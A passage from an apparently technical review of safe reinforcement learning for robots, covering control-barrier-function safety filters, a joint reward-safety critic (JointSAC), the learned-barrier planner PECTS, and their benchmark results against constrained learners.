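Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without any protection. It had come to depend on the filter, like the quadrotor that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with only a weak penalty. Adding the safety reward largely prevented this. Training with both the reward and the filter scored 92.7%, against 91.9% for the reward alone, but 1,000 layouts are too few to distinguish the two. With random disturbances of the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, which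 is unlikely to be chance.

The filter's clearest benefits came during training, when it prevented violations and sped up convergence. At deployment, it still cut failures from 73 to 10 in 1,000 layouts. A designer should therefore keep the filter after training if the machine can run it.

Yang and colleagues prove that their continuous-time condition nearly guarantees the discrete-time one when the steps are short. The proof assumes that the controller sets the velocity directly and that the barrier h is smooth. In the navigation tests, the barrier is the smallest of the distances to the walls and obstacles, so it has kinks, and the filter considers only the nearest surface. A robot near a corner, 0.010 from one wall and 0.015 from the other, can therefore pass through the second wall in a single step of 0.02 seconds at a speed of 1.

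They also trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it on the hardware without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command directed it toward them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms.

The barrier for the stairs was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. This distance was available in the simulator, but the robot had no sensor for the terrain, so it could not have run the filter. A barrier that the robot cannot measure can be used only in training. The hardware runs are demonstrations without success rates. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalised the force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not be the only cause of the results.

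### What a filter costs in reward

Barriers are usually criticized for being too cautious. For example, the margin needed to certify the Walker robot cut its return by 87%. Such losses are not inherent in filtering. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter allows every safe action, so the best safe policy remains available.

Besides a perfect filter and a learning algorithm that converges, the theorem has three conditions:

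- Every episode starts in the recoverable set.

- The dynamics, rewards and filter stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.

- The same filter remains in place at deployment.

The theorem therefore does not cover a filter whose model or margin improves as the machine learns, which many designers of online learners want. It also does not cover a policy that runs without its filter, as the policy on Yang and colleagues' robot did.

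Barrier filters are stricter than a perfect filter, but how much this reduces the reward depends on the task. In the earlier example, where next x = x + 0.1u, with u between −1 and 1 and an upper limit of 1, a perfect filter lets the machine go from 0 to the limit in 10 steps. Under a barrier condition with η = 0.2, the machine is still 0.16 away after 10 steps and needs 23 to get within 0.01. If the reward at each step equals x, the barrier lowers the total over 500 steps by about 1 unit out of 495. The delay would reduce the reward far more in a task that rewards repeated dashes to the limit and back.

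Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car that had to stay inside a square wall while reaching a goal or circling at speed. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop. This filter allowed no violations during training in five runs per task, and its returns matched or exceeded those of CPO and of soft actor-critic without a filter. A second filter, which used a learned safety value instead of simulating ahead, allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline.

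These counts start only after the filter is ready, so they exclude any violations that occurred while training the fallback policy. That training took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the two tasks. One filter can serve many tasks, so this training doesn't have to be repeated for each one. But the filter with no violations also needs a simulator that matches the machine.

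### One value for reward and safety

Rao and colleagues try to make the learned policy as strict as a filter without using one. Their safety critic estimates the smallest distance to the limits, or safety margin, that the current policy will ever have. A negative value means that the policy will eventually leave the safe region. A joint critic estimates future reward but caps it according to the safety critic. When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the joint value is approximately

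Q = min(r + value of the next state, K × smallest future margin),

where r is the immediate reward and K is a positive constant. Rewards are never negative in this method, so an action that leads to a violation scores below zero however much reward it earns first. In a Lagrangian sum, enough reward can outweigh a short violation.

| Action | Future reward | Smallest margin | Value with K = 1,000 | Value with K = 2,000 |
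|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.05 | 50 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −0.1 | −100 | −200 |
| C | 60 | 0.2 | 60 | 60 |

Action A is the best safe choice. With K = 1,000, the cap makes A look worse than C, so the learner is too cautious. With K = 2,000, the learner chooses A.

Rao and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best safe one for a finite number of states, under several conditions. The learner must get close enough to a safe solution, the safety critic must learn much faster than the joint critic, and K must be at least

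(2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ).

R is the largest reward per step, and δ is the smallest safety value among the policies that the proof covers. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, K must be at least 10,100. If δ is zero, no finite K is enough.

They checked this on a double integrator whose position had to stay between −1 and 1, with a reward that drew it towards 1.2. With K = 20,000, the joint method matched the best safe return exactly. With K = 10,000, it fell short by 0.54 on average, and with K = 1,000 by 5.6. Filters added to an unconstrained policy fell short by 0.30 to 0.45. No method violated the limit.

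The filters in this test used the exact recoverable set, so their loss came from the training. The unconstrained critic had learned to assign high values to routes to 1.2 that the filter would later block. Oh and colleagues' theorem implies that a learner trained through a perfect filter could have avoided this loss, but Rao and colleagues did not include such a learner in the comparison.

A version called JointSAC uses neural networks for larger machines. The table gives the average return and cost on four of the 11 tasks. PCPO, a method related to CPO, first improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the budget.

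| Task | JointSAC | Filter on an unconstrained policy | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0 | 1,374 / 0 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 | 35 / 1.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0 | 973 / 0 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 2,238 / 0 | 1,152 / 0 | 422 / 0 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |

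JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03 on any task, and it usually earned far more reward than the filter. Part of this success comes from tuning, because Rao and colleagues chose K separately for each task, as the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable learning. The safety critic learned only twice as fast as the joint critic, whereas the proof requires the ratio of their speeds to grow without limit.

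The method does not guarantee safety during training, which, according to the paper, would also require a safe start and safe exploration. It is therefore an alternative to constrained reinforcement learning for obtaining a safe final policy, but it does not replace a safety filter on a machine that is still learning.

### Learning the barrier and the model together

In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) remove the need to supply a model or a barrier in advance. Their method, PECTS, trains several neural networks to predict the next state and its spread, and another to represent the barrier function h. A simulated laser scanner labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so the robot can learn about a wall without touching it.

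The planner samples sequences of 25 or 40 actions and rejects any sequence that breaks the following condition at some step:

h(predicted average next state) ≥ 0.95h(current state) + L × spread.

L, which is 1 in the experiments, limits how steeply h can change. For one of the simulated robots, the noise alone gives a spread of about 0.0013. Once h is below 0.026, every accepted action must therefore increase it, which creates a buffer in front of the wall. If the planner finds no acceptable sequence in five attempts, it ignores the reward and tries to restore the margin.

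This recovery mode was needed early in training and less often later. The method therefore protects the system least at the start, when neither the model nor the barrier is reliable. It addresses the objection about missing models better than the objection about harm during training.

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS and three constrained learners, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, on three simulated robots with two tasks each. They ran 1,000 episodes per task, spread over five trained policies. PECTS was safe in every episode, while the constrained learners were safe in 77% to 100% of episodes. PECTS trained for 500 episodes, compared with 5,000 for the constrained learners.

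Another planner, which used a learned safety classifier and a large penalty instead of a barrier, was also safe in every episode on five of the six tasks and in 89.5% of episodes on the sixth. Planning and the safety sensor therefore seem to account for most of the advantage over constrained learning. On the two circling tasks where both planners were always safe, the barrier reduced the return by 4% and 6%. On the three goal-reaching tasks, PECTS succeeded more often.

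The sensor's design also uses some prior knowledge. For the robot that controls its acceleration, the sensor enlarges the robot's outline in proportion to the square of the approach speed, just as stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The designer needs to know roughly how hard the robot can brake to choose the right proportion. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on complex sensors for such robots.

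They also derive an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set. In one episode with a simulated car, the bound for the next 25 steps (half a second) stayed close to zero, but the bounds for the next 40 and 50 steps rose near obstacles. The calculation multiplies the current h by 0.95 for each step, which leaves 28% of it after 25 steps, 8% after 50 and almost none after a 1,000-step episode. It also uses the true noise distribution, which a learner would not have. The test episodes are better evidence of safety over a whole run. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the average risk of failure across the five policies on a task is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence.
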